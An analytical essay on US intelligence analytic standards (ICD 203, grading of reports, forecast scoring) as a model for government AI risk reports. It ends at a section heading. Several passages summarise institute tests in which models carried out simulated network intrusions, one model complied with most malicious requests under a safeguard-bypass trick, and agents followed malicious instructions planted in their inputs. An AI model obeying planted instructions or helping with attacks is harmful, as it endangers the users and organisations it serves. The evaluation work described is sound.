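# US intelligence analytic standards after 2004 as a model for government AI risk assessment

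## What the reforms were meant to fix, and what AI institutes produce

The analytic standards of the US intelligence community are rules for how its analysts state, source, test and defend their judgments. Congress called for such rules in 2004, two years after the intelligence agencies wrongly judged that Iraq held chemical and biological weapons. In 2007 the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees those agencies, issued the rules as Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203).

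The directive governs analytic products, finished reports in which analysts give decision-makers their judgments. Intercepted calls, satellite photographs and informants' stories are raw reporting, which enters an analytic product once an analyst has weighed it and drawn a conclusion. Many of these products are short, and some go into the President's Daily Brief, a summary that the agencies prepare.

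The National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) is the most formal kind of intelligence assessment. The National Intelligence Council, a body of senior analysts who now work under the Director of National Intelligence, manages each estimate. One of its officers agrees on the questions with the officials who requested the estimate, analysts write a draft, and agency representatives review it line by line before the agency heads approve it. An agency that disagrees can include its dissent in the text. The readers are the president, cabinet officials, military commanders and members of Congress. Few of them see the underlying reports, so they rely on the estimate's wording to judge how good the evidence was.

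The rules now also matter outside intelligence, because governments have begun to issue similar judgments about artificial intelligence. In October 2026 Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, took charge of a White House task force that has 120 days to report on AI risks, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*.

### The faults of the October 2002 estimate

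The agencies put together the estimate on Iraq in about three weeks. It stated flatly that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but American inspectors found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion. Some of the sources had been weak, and readers had no way to know it. For example, the claim that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological agents rested almost entirely on one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had been questioned by German rather than American intelligence. Much of the rest was assumption. Iraq had once had such weapons and had hidden them from inspectors, so analysts assumed it still had them and presented that assumption as a finding.

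The other two faults concern how analysts handled doubt. They attached "high confidence" to several of the main judgments without explaining what that meant or what justified it. In a 2019 paper that ODNI (the Director's office) released in 2024, researchers at the National Intelligence University list the Iraq estimate as one of several from those years that did not explain their confidence language. The analysts also did not seriously test other explanations of what they saw, such as the possibility that Iraq had destroyed its stocks and was evasive for other reasons. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear program, but no agency disputed that Iraq held chemical and biological weapons.

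The reforms had causes besides Iraq. The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *National Intelligence Reform Act of 2004* (2004) names the 9/11 Commission's report as the immediate origin of the bill, most of which dealt with who should be in charge. The final law's provisions on analysis seem to respond more to the Iraq estimate. According to the paper in ODNI's release, Congress wanted someone to check whether analytic products "properly caveat and express uncertainties or confidence in analytic judgments". Such a check cannot ensure that a judgment is true. Analysts who avoided all four faults might still have concluded that Iraq had the weapons, but their readers would have seen how little support the conclusion had.

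### The AI institutes

An AI institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and advises on their risks. Britain's began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and describes itself as the first state-backed organization of its kind. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count similar bodies in ten other countries. They point out that UK AISI cannot compel a company to hand over a model and relies on developers' goodwill.

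The American body has had three names. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI; "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The second change came after mid-June, when a Chinese company released a model that the center later assessed as CAISI, and by 12 October, when CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* used the new name.

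Both bodies mainly produce capability evaluations, tests of what a model can do in areas such as hacking or biology. The American center had completed more than 40 by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Developers often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can test capabilities the safeguards would otherwise block. The center concentrates on "demonstrable risks" and works with the intelligence agencies, among others, on methods and evaluations (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*).

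The US center is small. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The story is mainly about the center's independence from the White House, but it also reports that the center has stopped publishing its research. That may be too sweeping, since NIST lists guidance under the center's new name on handling incidents during training and testing. Still, by August 2026 members of Congress were asking why the reports on individual AI systems had stopped.

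### Measurement, inference and forecast

The institutes make three kinds of statement, and a single test can lead to all three. On 1 December 2026 UK AISI published the results of Zero Energy, its hardest hacking test so far. The test used a simulated company network with fairly strong defenses and no deliberately planted way in. A model started with access to the network but no login, and had to recover the stored password data of the administrator account that controlled the research systems. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

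Those are measurements of what happened in a test, and anyone with the same models and the same network could repeat it. They can still mislead. If a model finishes 3 of 10 runs, the usual 95% interval for its true success rate stretches from about 7% to about 65%, and even 10 successes out of 10 are compatible with a true rate of 70%. It can also be unclear exactly what the testers timed. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's time for solving Zero Energy as just over five hours, a third of the median, perhaps because that figure describes a single fast run. The test was also slightly easier than its designers intended, because a badly configured router let the model reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

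An inference is a conclusion drawn from a test about something nobody observed in it. UK AISI made one when it wrote that the models' capabilities "likely exceed what we have shared". It gave as its reason that the models had carried out original security research on their own, which it had not seen before. It asked readers to treat the result as a lower bound. The result also depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance. The institute noted separately that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the result.

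But some of the test conditions made the attack easier. No security team was watching the simulated network, the testers had switched off one of the standard Windows protections for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest security updates. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on computer security, therefore warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization. The two inferences are compatible and draw on the same runs, but a reader who saw only one would get a very different idea of the danger from a reader who saw only the other.

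A third inference is that such a model could help a novice carry out an attack. Many officials want this inference most, but Zero Energy does not support it. Help Net Security notes that UK AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. Supporting the inference would require evidence on what unskilled people manage to do with the model, whether its safeguards hold when switched on, and how soon a defender would notice the attack.

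UK AISI also makes forecasts. Alongside the Zero Energy results, it wrote that it had no evidence that the acceleration in hacking capabilities would slow. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham read out a conclusion from a letter the institute had sent him. The institute believed, while remaining "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The Straits Times article that reported the remark, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, also reports a warning from the NCSC that Britain should be prepared for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years.

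Any of these statements would be hard to prove wrong. A claim that something "could" happen is compatible with every outcome. The NCSC gave a period of two years, but if they pass without incident, its advice to be prepared will not have been wrong. By contrast, people could check a statement such as "there is a 70% chance that by December 2028 an attack carried out mainly by an AI model will interrupt a British power or water supply for more than a day", even if they disagreed about what counts as "mainly".

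Intelligence standards deal mainly with inferences and forecasts because analysts seldom run experiments. Instead, they draw judgments from fragments of information that other people have collected, often about something a foreign government is trying to hide. The 2007 directive reflects this by requiring analysts to state their level of confidence in their "analytic judgments" and explain its basis.

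ICD 203 only partly covers measurement. It requires analysts to describe the quality of their data and methods, which should reveal a problem such as a misconfigured router. But it has no rule on how many runs are enough or how hard testers should try to elicit a model's best performance. For those, an institute needs statistics and good test design. NIST has its own guidance on these subjects, including a document on the statistical validity of language model evaluations.

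### Probability, confidence and the Brier score

An inference or forecast usually carries two kinds of uncertainty. Probability is how likely the thing is to be true or to happen. Confidence, which US analysts rate as low, moderate or high, is how well founded the judgment is. An analyst can give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads with high confidence. The same analyst might give a 50% chance to a coup in a country the agencies know almost nothing about, but with low confidence, because one good report could change the estimate a lot.

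Likelihood and confidence are not fully independent. In the paper in ODNI's release, the researchers give an example in which analysts judge, with low confidence, that Sylvania "almost certainly" will invade Freedonia tomorrow. The researchers call this pairing nonsensical. Evidence too poor to support a judgment can hardly support near-certainty.

Probabilities have an advantage over confidence levels, which is that people can score them afterwards. The usual tool is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. Let *p* be the stated probability and *o* the outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score is (*p* − *o*)², averaged over all the forecasts, and lower is better. For a forecast of 70%:

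- if the event happens, (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09;
- if it does not, (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49.

Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% can expect 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. One who says 90% to sound decisive can expect 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as answering 50%. Because the errors are squared, every figure other than 70% has a worse expected score, so forecasters do best by reporting the probability they believe.

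The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Suppose two analysts forecast the same 100 yes-or-no questions, 40 of which turn out to be yes. The first answers 40% every time. The second answers 70% on half of the questions, where 35 turn out yes, and 10% on the other half, where 5 do. The first analyst has told the reader nothing about which events were more likely. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the difference between their Brier scores, 0.24 for the first and 0.15 for the second, comes entirely from discrimination.

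Forecasting scores require many forecasts with clear outcomes. A single miss shows very little, even one as serious as the Iraq estimate, because a well-calibrated analyst will be wrong on one in ten of the forecasts made with 90% confidence. Comparing forecasters also requires the same questions, or at least equally hard ones. A good score does not show that a report was honest about its sources or soundly reasoned, which is most of what the reformers of 2004 wanted.

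The standards may make reports clearer, so that a reader can tell evidence from assumption and knows how sure the analysts are. They may also make judgments more accurate, but evidence that reports are clearer doesn't show this. Greater accuracy would show up in calibration, discrimination and the Brier score.

The other question is whether the standards fit AI. An AI institute can rerun a test, which the analysts of 2002 could not do. Its forecasts are harder to check because they concern a technology that changes within months and events for which there may be no earlier cases to count.

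## What the law and ICD 203 require, and how compliance is graded

### Section 1019 of the 2004 act

The legal basis of the standards is section 1019 of the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. It gave the Director of National Intelligence 180 days to make one person or office responsible for the quality of finished products from every intelligence agency. Under the U.S. Code's *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity* (2021), those products had to be timely, objective, independent of political considerations and based on all available intelligence. They also had to follow "the standards of proper analytic tradecraft", meaning the profession's working methods. Congress left the Director to decide which methods were proper.

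The reviewer may supervise analysis in general but may not take part in producing any particular report, and so never has to grade their own work. Each year the reviewer chooses some topics and examines in detail what the agencies have written about them. A review should establish whether the analysts:

- drew on all the available sources of intelligence;
- properly described the quality and reliability of those sources;
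- properly expressed their uncertainty or confidence;
- kept the intelligence apart from their own assumptions and judgments;
- included alternative analyses where appropriate.

Apart from the item on using every source, the list matches the faults of the Iraq estimate almost one for one. It doesn't cover whether the judgments later proved right, so a reviewer could complete it on the day a report came out. Neighboring sections of the act cover alternative analysis (section 1017) and an official who hears analysts' complaints (section 1020).

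The Director originally had to send the congressional intelligence committees a written report on every review by 1 December each year. Congress replaced the report with a briefing in 2019 and ended the briefing requirement in December 2025.

In the meantime Congress had added rules on training and complaints through the defense authorization act, a yearly military policy law that often covers the intelligence agencies too. The act of December 2022 required yearly training on ICD 203 and required agency heads to certify to Congress whether all their analysts had completed it. According to the notes in the U.S. Code, it also required a yearly report on breaches of the standards that people had reported to an ombudsman. The agencies had to explain, once, how they weighed compliance when deciding on bonuses and promotions. These provisions expire on 23 December 2027.

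U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) now requires the training to be a separate course that covers how to report bias or politicization. The yearly report must now list every product that drew a complaint. The act also added a yearly survey of intelligence staff on analytic objectivity and requires five agencies to run their own surveys for two years.

The law now requires that Congress receive a list of reports that someone complained about, but no longer requires findings on reports that a reviewer picked and examined. The list is a poor substitute because it depends on whether analysts are willing to complain. ICD 203 still requires an ODNI deputy to prepare review findings for Congress, but the Director can change a directive without a vote.

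### The five analytic standards

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which contains ICD 203, turns the qualities listed in section 1019 into five analytic standards. To be objective, analysts must be aware of their own assumptions, use reasoning techniques that reveal and reduce bias, and consider contrary information. To be independent of political consideration, they may not shape an assessment to suit an audience, an agenda or a policy. To be timely, they need to know their readers' schedules well enough to deliver a report while someone can still act on it. They should use all available sources and work with the people who collect intelligence to fill important gaps.

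The remaining analytic standard requires a product to follow nine tradecraft standards, which contain most of the practical detail. Analysts adapt how they apply them to suit the product's purpose, sources, deadline and readers, so a half-page note written overnight doesn't need everything that a National Intelligence Estimate needs.

### The nine tradecraft standards

The list starts with sourcing. Analysts should identify the sources and methods behind a judgment and describe whatever affects their quality and credibility. They do this with source descriptors, which follow rules in a companion directive, ICD 206. A descriptor can cover how old the information is, whether a foreign government may have planted it, whether the source was in a position to know it, whether anyone has validated the source, and what motives or biases the source may have.

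Each descriptor covers one source, so a reader could go through a dozen of them without noticing that the whole argument depends on a single source. ICD 206 therefore also describes a source summary statement, in which analysts assess the evidence as a whole and explain which sources matter most to the main judgments. Such a statement would have required analysts to disclose how much the Iraq estimate depended on Curveball. ODNI "strongly" encourages these statements but does not require them, even though they address that failure more directly than descriptors do. A supplement to ICD 206 sets stricter rules for citing public and commercial information, according to GovCIO Media's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*.

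The standard on uncertainty covers both probability and confidence. Analysts should explain what makes them unsure, such as old or missing information, and what new evidence would make them more or less certain. They must express probability using a fixed set of terms, each with a numerical range. They must not put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence.

Analysts should also distinguish the intelligence itself from their own assumptions and judgments. The directive defines an assumption as a supposition that frames or supports an argument, and a judgment as a conclusion based on information, analysis and assumptions. Analysts should state the assumptions that an argument depends on or that fill an important gap, but they don't have to list every one. They should also explain how the judgment would be affected if an assumption were wrong.

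In 2002 the analysts could have met this standard by writing something like, "Inspectors have not accounted for all of Iraq's old chemical weapons. We assume that Iraq kept the missing ones. If it destroyed them, we have little other evidence that it has any today." The president could have seen from the last sentence how much of the conclusion depended on something nobody had checked. But no rule can make analysts state an assumption they do not know they are making, and some of the analysts in 2002 may have thought the hidden stocks were a fact.

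The standard on alternatives requires analysts to identify and assess plausible hypotheses besides their own, especially when they are very uncertain or when an unlikely event would have serious consequences. They should also name indicators, observable signs that an alternative is becoming more or less likely.

The standard on customer relevance requires analysts to address what their findings imply for the officials who read them. The Cipher Brief's *case for analytic tradecraft reform* objects that this standard is listed fifth of the nine, on the sixth page of an eight-page document, so analysts may think it minor. The standard on argument requires analysts to state a clear main message at the start, reason coherently from the evidence, and acknowledge significant contrary information. The standard on visual information requires a chart, map or table wherever one would convey something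 better than text.

Under ICD 203's standard on changed judgments, analysts should state whether a major judgment agrees with what their agency published before, departs from it, or is the first on its topic. If the judgment has changed, they should say whether new information or different reasoning changed it. They should avoid boilerplate, and daily reports need not confirm that nothing is new. Analysts should also point out significant disagreements between agencies.

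Suppose an agency said in January that a coup was unlikely and says in June that it is likely. Without an explanation, the official reading the June report cannot tell why the judgment changed, and may not notice that it did. If a new informant inside the army caused the change, the official will want to know how good the informant is. If the analysts only reread the old reports, the official may reasonably ask what they missed the first time.

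Under ICD 203's accuracy standard, analysts should make the most accurate judgments that the available information permits, and should not avoid difficult judgments to reduce the risk of being wrong. They should also specify the likelihood, timing and nature of what they expect, so that readers understand them as intended. The directive notes that clear meaning permits an assessment of accuracy "when all necessary information is available", but it assigns nobody to make that assessment. It assigns duties for reviews, training, lessons learned and complaints, but none for scoring past forecasts.

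*ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, 2018) lists several reasons officials and scholars have given for not scoring the accuracy of forecasts: a probabilistic forecast is never simply right or wrong, every intelligence question is unique, and the work would cost too much. Calibration and the Brier score largely answer the first objection, since they apply to many forecasts together. Cost is a more serious obstacle, because someone has to establish what happened in each case.

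Most of these instructions use the word "should". Within the nine tradecraft standards, the directive uses "must" only for the wording of probability and confidence. An agency can therefore fall somewhat short on sourcing or analysis of alternatives without clearly breaking a rule, which helps explain why ODNI grades products on a scale rather than pass or fail.

### How the directive has changed

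ODNI first issued ICD 203 on 21 June 2007. James Clapper, then the Director, signed its replacement on 2 January 2015. Two technical amendments since then have not changed the nine tradecraft standards.

When ODNI issued the directive in 2015, the head of the Analytic Integrity and Standards Group, the office that grades products, was also the ombudsman. One amendment gave the ombudsman post to a senior official with no other job at ODNI. The published copy dates this change 21 January 2022, which cannot be right, because the amendment cites a memorandum signed on 22 August 2022. The DIA Office of the Inspector General (2023), which audits the Defense Intelligence Agency, cites the directive "as amended" in describing a report of 31 March 2023, so the change probably came between the memorandum and that report. The other amendment, which has no legible date, requires agency heads to ensure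 that analysts receive yearly training on the standards. Congress had demanded such training in December 2022, so this amendment presumably came after that.

In May 2026 the Senate Intelligence Committee sent the full Senate the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill that would take the standards out of the Director's control by writing all nine into law. It would also change most uses of "should" to "shall". Products of 300 words or more would need a section explaining their sources, uncertainties, assumptions, alternatives and changes of judgment, unless they were for the President's Daily Brief. Agency heads would have to develop measures of adherence and use them to evaluate individual analysts. Analysts' careers could then depend partly on these scores, so it would matter a great deal whether two graders gave the same report the same score.

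### How evaluators grade a product

ICD 203 provides for grading by both the individual agencies and ODNI. Each agency must evaluate its own products against the standards and report annually to ODNI on its program. ODNI reviews products from all the agencies, concentrating each year on chosen regions or subjects. It says it evaluates "hundreds" of products and also interviews senior officials who read them. In the armed forces, tradecraft evaluation boards evaluate the products. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2023) found that the Army, Navy and Marine Corps intelligence centers ran these boards as required and that U.S. Cyber Command ran them voluntarily, though all four had modified parts of their programs because of the pandemic.

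ODNI's graders use the *Rating Scale for Evaluating Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, which ODNI has not published. The fullest public description is a blog post by Tim van Gelder, who belonged to a University of Melbourne research group that worked with the scale. For each tradecraft standard, the 26-page scale gives a definition, brief instructions for each grade, and about a page of further guidance. The grades are Poor (0), Fair (1), Good (2) and Excellent (3).

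The accuracy standard is the exception, since its grades are not numerical but Unclear, Conditioned and Unconditioned. These labels suggest that evaluators look at how clearly an analyst has committed to a judgment and whether the judgment is conditional. The grades do not measure whether the predicted event happened.

Two evaluators read the product, discuss it and agree on their grades, and a third checks the result. They also write comments explaining each grade. The grades go into a database that ODNI can use to produce statistics. The scale contains no instruction to add up the grades, so a product could just receive a profile of separate grades, such as Good on sourcing and Poor on alternatives. However, van Gelder suspects that managers find it hard to resist combining the grades into a single number.

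### How far graders agree

The research arm of the US intelligence community funded the Melbourne group's project, and in two papers the group's members and colleagues tested whether people apply the scale consistently. Both papers report an intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between reports. A value of 1 means the raters agree perfectly, while 0 means a report's score depends entirely on who marked it and on chance. By a common convention, values under 0.40 are poor, 0.40 to 0.59 fair, 0.60 to 0.74 good, and 0.75 or more excellent.

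For the 2018 paper, Marcoci and colleagues recruited 41 postgraduate students in London and gave them 27 short reports on invented intelligence problems. Three students marked each report after about half an hour with the scale and no training. The correlation between their marks was 0.29, and it fell to zero when the researchers tried a scoring system that gave more weight to evidence and reasoning than to presentation. The students should have agreed more if the standards were only common sense, as some critics had claimed.

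The researchers then trained 36 new students. Groups of two or three spent 45 minutes agreeing on how to mark a practice report, after which each student marked one of 13 reports alone. For the ten reports with three markers, the correlation rose to 0.61. Across all 13 reports, the average gap between two students' total scores fell from 5.6 points to 4.1.

That improvement is uncertain, because with only ten reports the 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.10 to 0.89. The researchers had also picked the reports that produced the worst agreement in the first experiment, and extreme results tend to be less extreme the second time. Students who had trained together marked the same report, so they may have agreed because their group had settled on its own reading of the scale, which another group might not share.

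A larger study avoided most of these problems. In *Better Together* (2019), Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues had 15 raters each mark the same 64 reports over four days. The raters were current or former humanities postgraduates with experience of marking essays. They trained together for two hours on sample reports, then worked without discussing their marks. As in the earlier paper, the researchers left out the standard on changed judgments, because the invented problems had no previous reports to compare.

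| Raters whose scores were averaged | Intraclass correlation | Conventional label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.366 | poor |
| 2 | 0.498 | fair |
| 3 | 0.608 | good |
| 6 | 0.768 | excellent |
| 15 | 0.897 | excellent |

Averaging helps for the same reason that several measurements beat one, which is that individual errors partly cancel. If *r* is the correlation for a single rater, a standard formula predicts the correlation for the average of *k* raters:

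*k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

With *r* = 0.366, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.63 for three raters and 0.90 for fifteen, close to what the study found. The formula assumes that the raters' errors are independent. If most raters overrate reports with neat headings, averaging preserves that error, and those raters will agree with one another even though their scores are too high.

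Marcoci and colleagues recommend at least three raters and advise "extreme caution" with any grade from one person. Even three is only just enough, since the 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.42 to 0.80, meaning some groups of three agreed much better than others. Dropping the standard on visual information raised the correlation for three raters from 0.608 to 0.759, almost as much as doubling the number of raters did.

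ODNI also uses three people, but its first two evaluators discuss the product and reach a consensus, whereas the researchers averaged scores that raters had given separately. Discussion can correct a misreading that averaging would leave in the score, but it can also let the more senior or stubborn evaluator decide the grade. ODNI's staff have more experience than the postgraduates had, but they grade longer and messier reports on problems that have no self-contained solution. The researchers do not claim to know which of these differences matters more.

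### Criticisms of the scale

After the marking, the 15 raters described what they had found difficult. Some felt the scale rewarded "box-ticking", because a report earned marks for including an element regardless of its quality. One said a writer who gave a probability with no explanation could get a Fair, while a writer who attempted an explanation and got it wrong could lose marks. Another had seen a report score highly for its clear message even though the report did not answer the question.

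Building on these complaints, van Gelder argues that a tired evaluator will look for signs that an analyst has separated evidence from assumption, such as the words "we assume", rather than do the harder work of finding out what the argument assumes. Some standards also combine separate qualities. For example, sourcing gets a single grade, though an analyst may describe a report's sources meticulously and its methods not at all. Other standards overlap, since it is hard to argue well for an explanation without considering the alternatives.

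He is also wary of adding up the grades. A simple total penalizes a missing chart as much as bad logic, and a report with a terrible reasoning error can make up the points elsewhere. Weights would help, but someone would have to choose them, and the right weights probably differ between an overnight note and a long estimate. Another possibility, which van Gelder credits to Mark Burgman, one of Marcoci's co-authors, is to rate no report Excellent overall unless its reasoning is Excellent and everything else is at least Good.

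His last objection is that the scale suits neither beginners nor experts. Two pages per standard cannot teach a novice to judge an argument, and an experienced reader could spot the serious flaws quickly without checking every item. He suggests that starting from full marks and subtracting for problems may be more efficient, at least when deciding whether a report needs more work.

These criticisms and the two studies come from the same circle of researchers, so van Gelder's post does not independently confirm the results. He also credits the scale with decades of accumulated experience and thinks the research justifies "cautious optimism" about its consistency.

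Some critics inside the profession go further, arguing that the standards are too elementary to contribute much and that grading finished reports belongs to an outdated, production-line idea of analysis, according to a National Intelligence University paper (2024). The paper responds that defenders and many critics agree the standards improve on what the agencies had before, and that they are a minimum, which raises "the collective floor, if not the shared ceiling". This is a reasonable defense of having standards, but it does not address van Gelder's point that a grader may reward the appearance of meeting them.

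### Two graders, one paragraph

Suppose that an agency publishes this paragraph about a foreign AI company:

> By the end of 2027, the company will likely release a model that can break into ordinary corporate networks unaided. Two engineers who left the company in the spring say it already has such a model. The company's published test scores have also doubled in a year. We assume its government will allow the release. If officials object, the company may keep the model for its own use.

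Two conscientious evaluators could grade it as follows. The scores are only illustrative, because the scale's detailed instructions are not public.

| Standard | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | 2: identifies the engineers' access and a second kind of evidence | 1: omits why the engineers left and which tests the company published |
| Uncertainty | 2: uses an approved term and supports it | 1: does not explain what makes the judgment uncertain |
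| Evidence and assumption | 3: labels the assumption and explains what follows if it is wrong | 1: misses a larger assumption, that better test scores mean real break-ins |
| Alternatives | 2: gives another outcome and what would cause it | 1: gives no likelihood and ignores the chance that the engineers are wrong |
| Argument | 2: puts the main message first and supports it | 2: agrees with Grader A |
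| Total out of 15 | 11 | 6 |

Both graders' readings are consistent with the directive. Grader A gives credit for what the paragraph contains, while Grader B deducts points for omitting what a careful analyst would have added. Their scores differ by five points, close to the average difference of 5.4 that Marcoci and colleagues found between untrained students, though those students graded on eight standards and this example uses five.

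A third evaluator might give it 9, for an average of 8.7. That average would be more stable than any one person's score, but it would leave out the most useful thing in the table, Grader B's remark about test scores. An analyst could use that remark to improve the paragraph, but would not know where to start if given only the average.

### What a high grade is evidence of

Thomas Fingar, the ODNI deputy who oversaw the writing of the 2007 directive, has said that data on thousands of products show that "in aggregate, we're getting better". Marcoci and colleagues quote him and ask in what sense. Higher grades could mean that analysts now describe their sources more fully and disclose more of their assumptions, which would help readers. They could also mean that analysts have learned what graders reward, or that graders have become more lenient. To check for leniency, today's evaluators could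 grade a batch of old reports without knowing their dates.

Some evidence suggests that grades reflect the quality of reasoning. In the 2018 paper, the untrained students' scores correlated at about 0.29 with the ratings of more experienced evaluators, and training strengthened the correlation. Those evaluators were the best comparison available, but they were not very independent, because they belonged to the research project and had already spent a lot of time discussing the problems and the reports.

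A high grade is much weaker evidence that a judgment is true. With honest sourcing, the Iraq estimate could have earned a far better grade for the same wrong conclusion. Two agencies could draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence and both deserve an Excellent. Evaluators could grade the paragraph about the AI company within an afternoon, even on accuracy, long before anyone knew whether the company had released the model.

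In the 2019 study, scores on the accuracy standard correlated only weakly with scores on the rest of the scale (0.19, against 0.38 to 0.53 for every other standard except visual information). The raters marked how clearly a report stated its judgments, and no one compared those judgments with later events, so the result does not show whether well-argued reports are more accurate. ODNI has a database of grades that could be the starting point for such a comparison, but ICD 203 does not assign anyone to make it.

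## How governments report AI risk now

Governments already publish a lot about AI risk, but few of the people who write it work under ICD 203 or similar standards. Most of it is technical reports from the AI institutes. There is also a British cyber threat assessment, a research review that an international group of experts wrote for governments, and a growing number of short public warnings. How these publications express uncertainty depends mostly on who wrote them.

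### Test results from UK AISI and CAISI

UK AISI often reports on a single model soon after a company announces it. One of these reports covered Claude Mythos Preview, from the American company Anthropic. According to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, the model was the first AI system to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network from start to finish. The institute made clear that this happened in a controlled test.

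In such reports, UK AISI conveys uncertainty mainly by giving the number of attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. If the two models were equally capable, a gap this large would still turn up by chance about a quarter of the time, so the results don't establish that Mythos Preview is twice as good. A statistician could work this out from the counts, but most officials would need someone to tell them.

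The institute's broadest publication is the Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, which draws on two years of tests of more than 30 models. It covers hacking, biology and chemistry, autonomous behavior, safeguards and influence on people. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), which the British government issued with it, describes the report as the institute's first public overview and as a "clear, authoritative picture" of what the models can do.

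UK AISI's biology results show how easily a measurement can turn into an inference. Human experts answered 38% of the institute's questions correctly, and the best models now do much better. The institute wrote that models "have far surpassed PhD-level expertise in biology". But the test only compared models with one group of people on one set of questions. Some of that group had no doctorate, since four years' work in biosecurity policy could qualify someone as an expert. The institute did add that knowledge alone is far from enough to match the help a PhD researcher can give in a laboratory, and that it tests planning and troubleshooting separately, but an official who reads only the claim about expertise will miss this.

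The American institute has published similar comparisons of Chinese and American models. In September 2025, when it was still called CAISI, it reported how three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek performed against four American models on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8%. CAISI also found that software agents built on that model were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with.

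The percentages are more informative than the ratio. "Twelve times as likely" could mean 6% against 0.5%, or 60% against 5%, and a company choosing a model would treat those very differently. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick went well beyond both figures when he said the evaluation showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". That may be right, but it also depends on what a company uses the model for and which safeguards it adds, neither of which CAISI tested. Under ICD 203, analysts would have to distinguish the test results from such a conclusion.

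### Assessments that look ahead

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) works much more like an intelligence agency. It is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence service, and in May 2025 it published an assessment of how AI would affect the cyber threat up to 2027. The NCSC used the British government's scale of probability terms. It judged, for example, that AI will "almost certainly" make parts of hacking operations more effective, and that there was a "realistic possibility" of critical systems becoming more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defenses did not improve.

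The NCSC's boldest forecast was that fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyberattacks were "unlikely" before 2027. Official writing about AI rarely gives an event, a date and a likelihood together. By late 2026 the forecast looked much less safe. Mythos Preview had completed its 32 steps in a simulation, and *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, lists attacks in which AI carries out several stages "with minimal human input" as an emerging trend. Whether such an attack makes the forecast wrong depends on how strictly one reads "fully automated" and "advanced", and the NCSC did not define either term precisely enough to settle the question. One wrong forecast would not show that the NCSC was badly calibrated.

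The International AI Safety Report 2026 is based on published research rather than its own tests. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the work, and more than 100 specialists from over 30 countries and international organizations contributed. According to Trowers & Hamlins, a law firm that summarized the report for its clients, the writers kept editorial independence and made no specific policy recommendations. The report uses work by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Forecasting Research Institute to describe possible futures. In the OECD's four scenarios for 2030, AI progress stalls, slows, continues at its present pace or speeds up.

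Bengio and his colleagues explain well why experts disagree and where evidence is missing, but they have no fixed vocabulary for probability. They report, for instance, that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. That wording fits almost any probability, but a minister deciding how much to spend on vaccines would want to know whether the chance of such help was nearer 1% or 60%.

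Scenarios without probabilities have the same weakness. If all four are plausible, almost any outcome in 2030 will match one of them, and nobody will be able to tell whether the forecasters had any skill. The scenarios do help readers prepare for several futures and discourage them from relying on just one.

### How UK AISI revised its estimate of hacking ability

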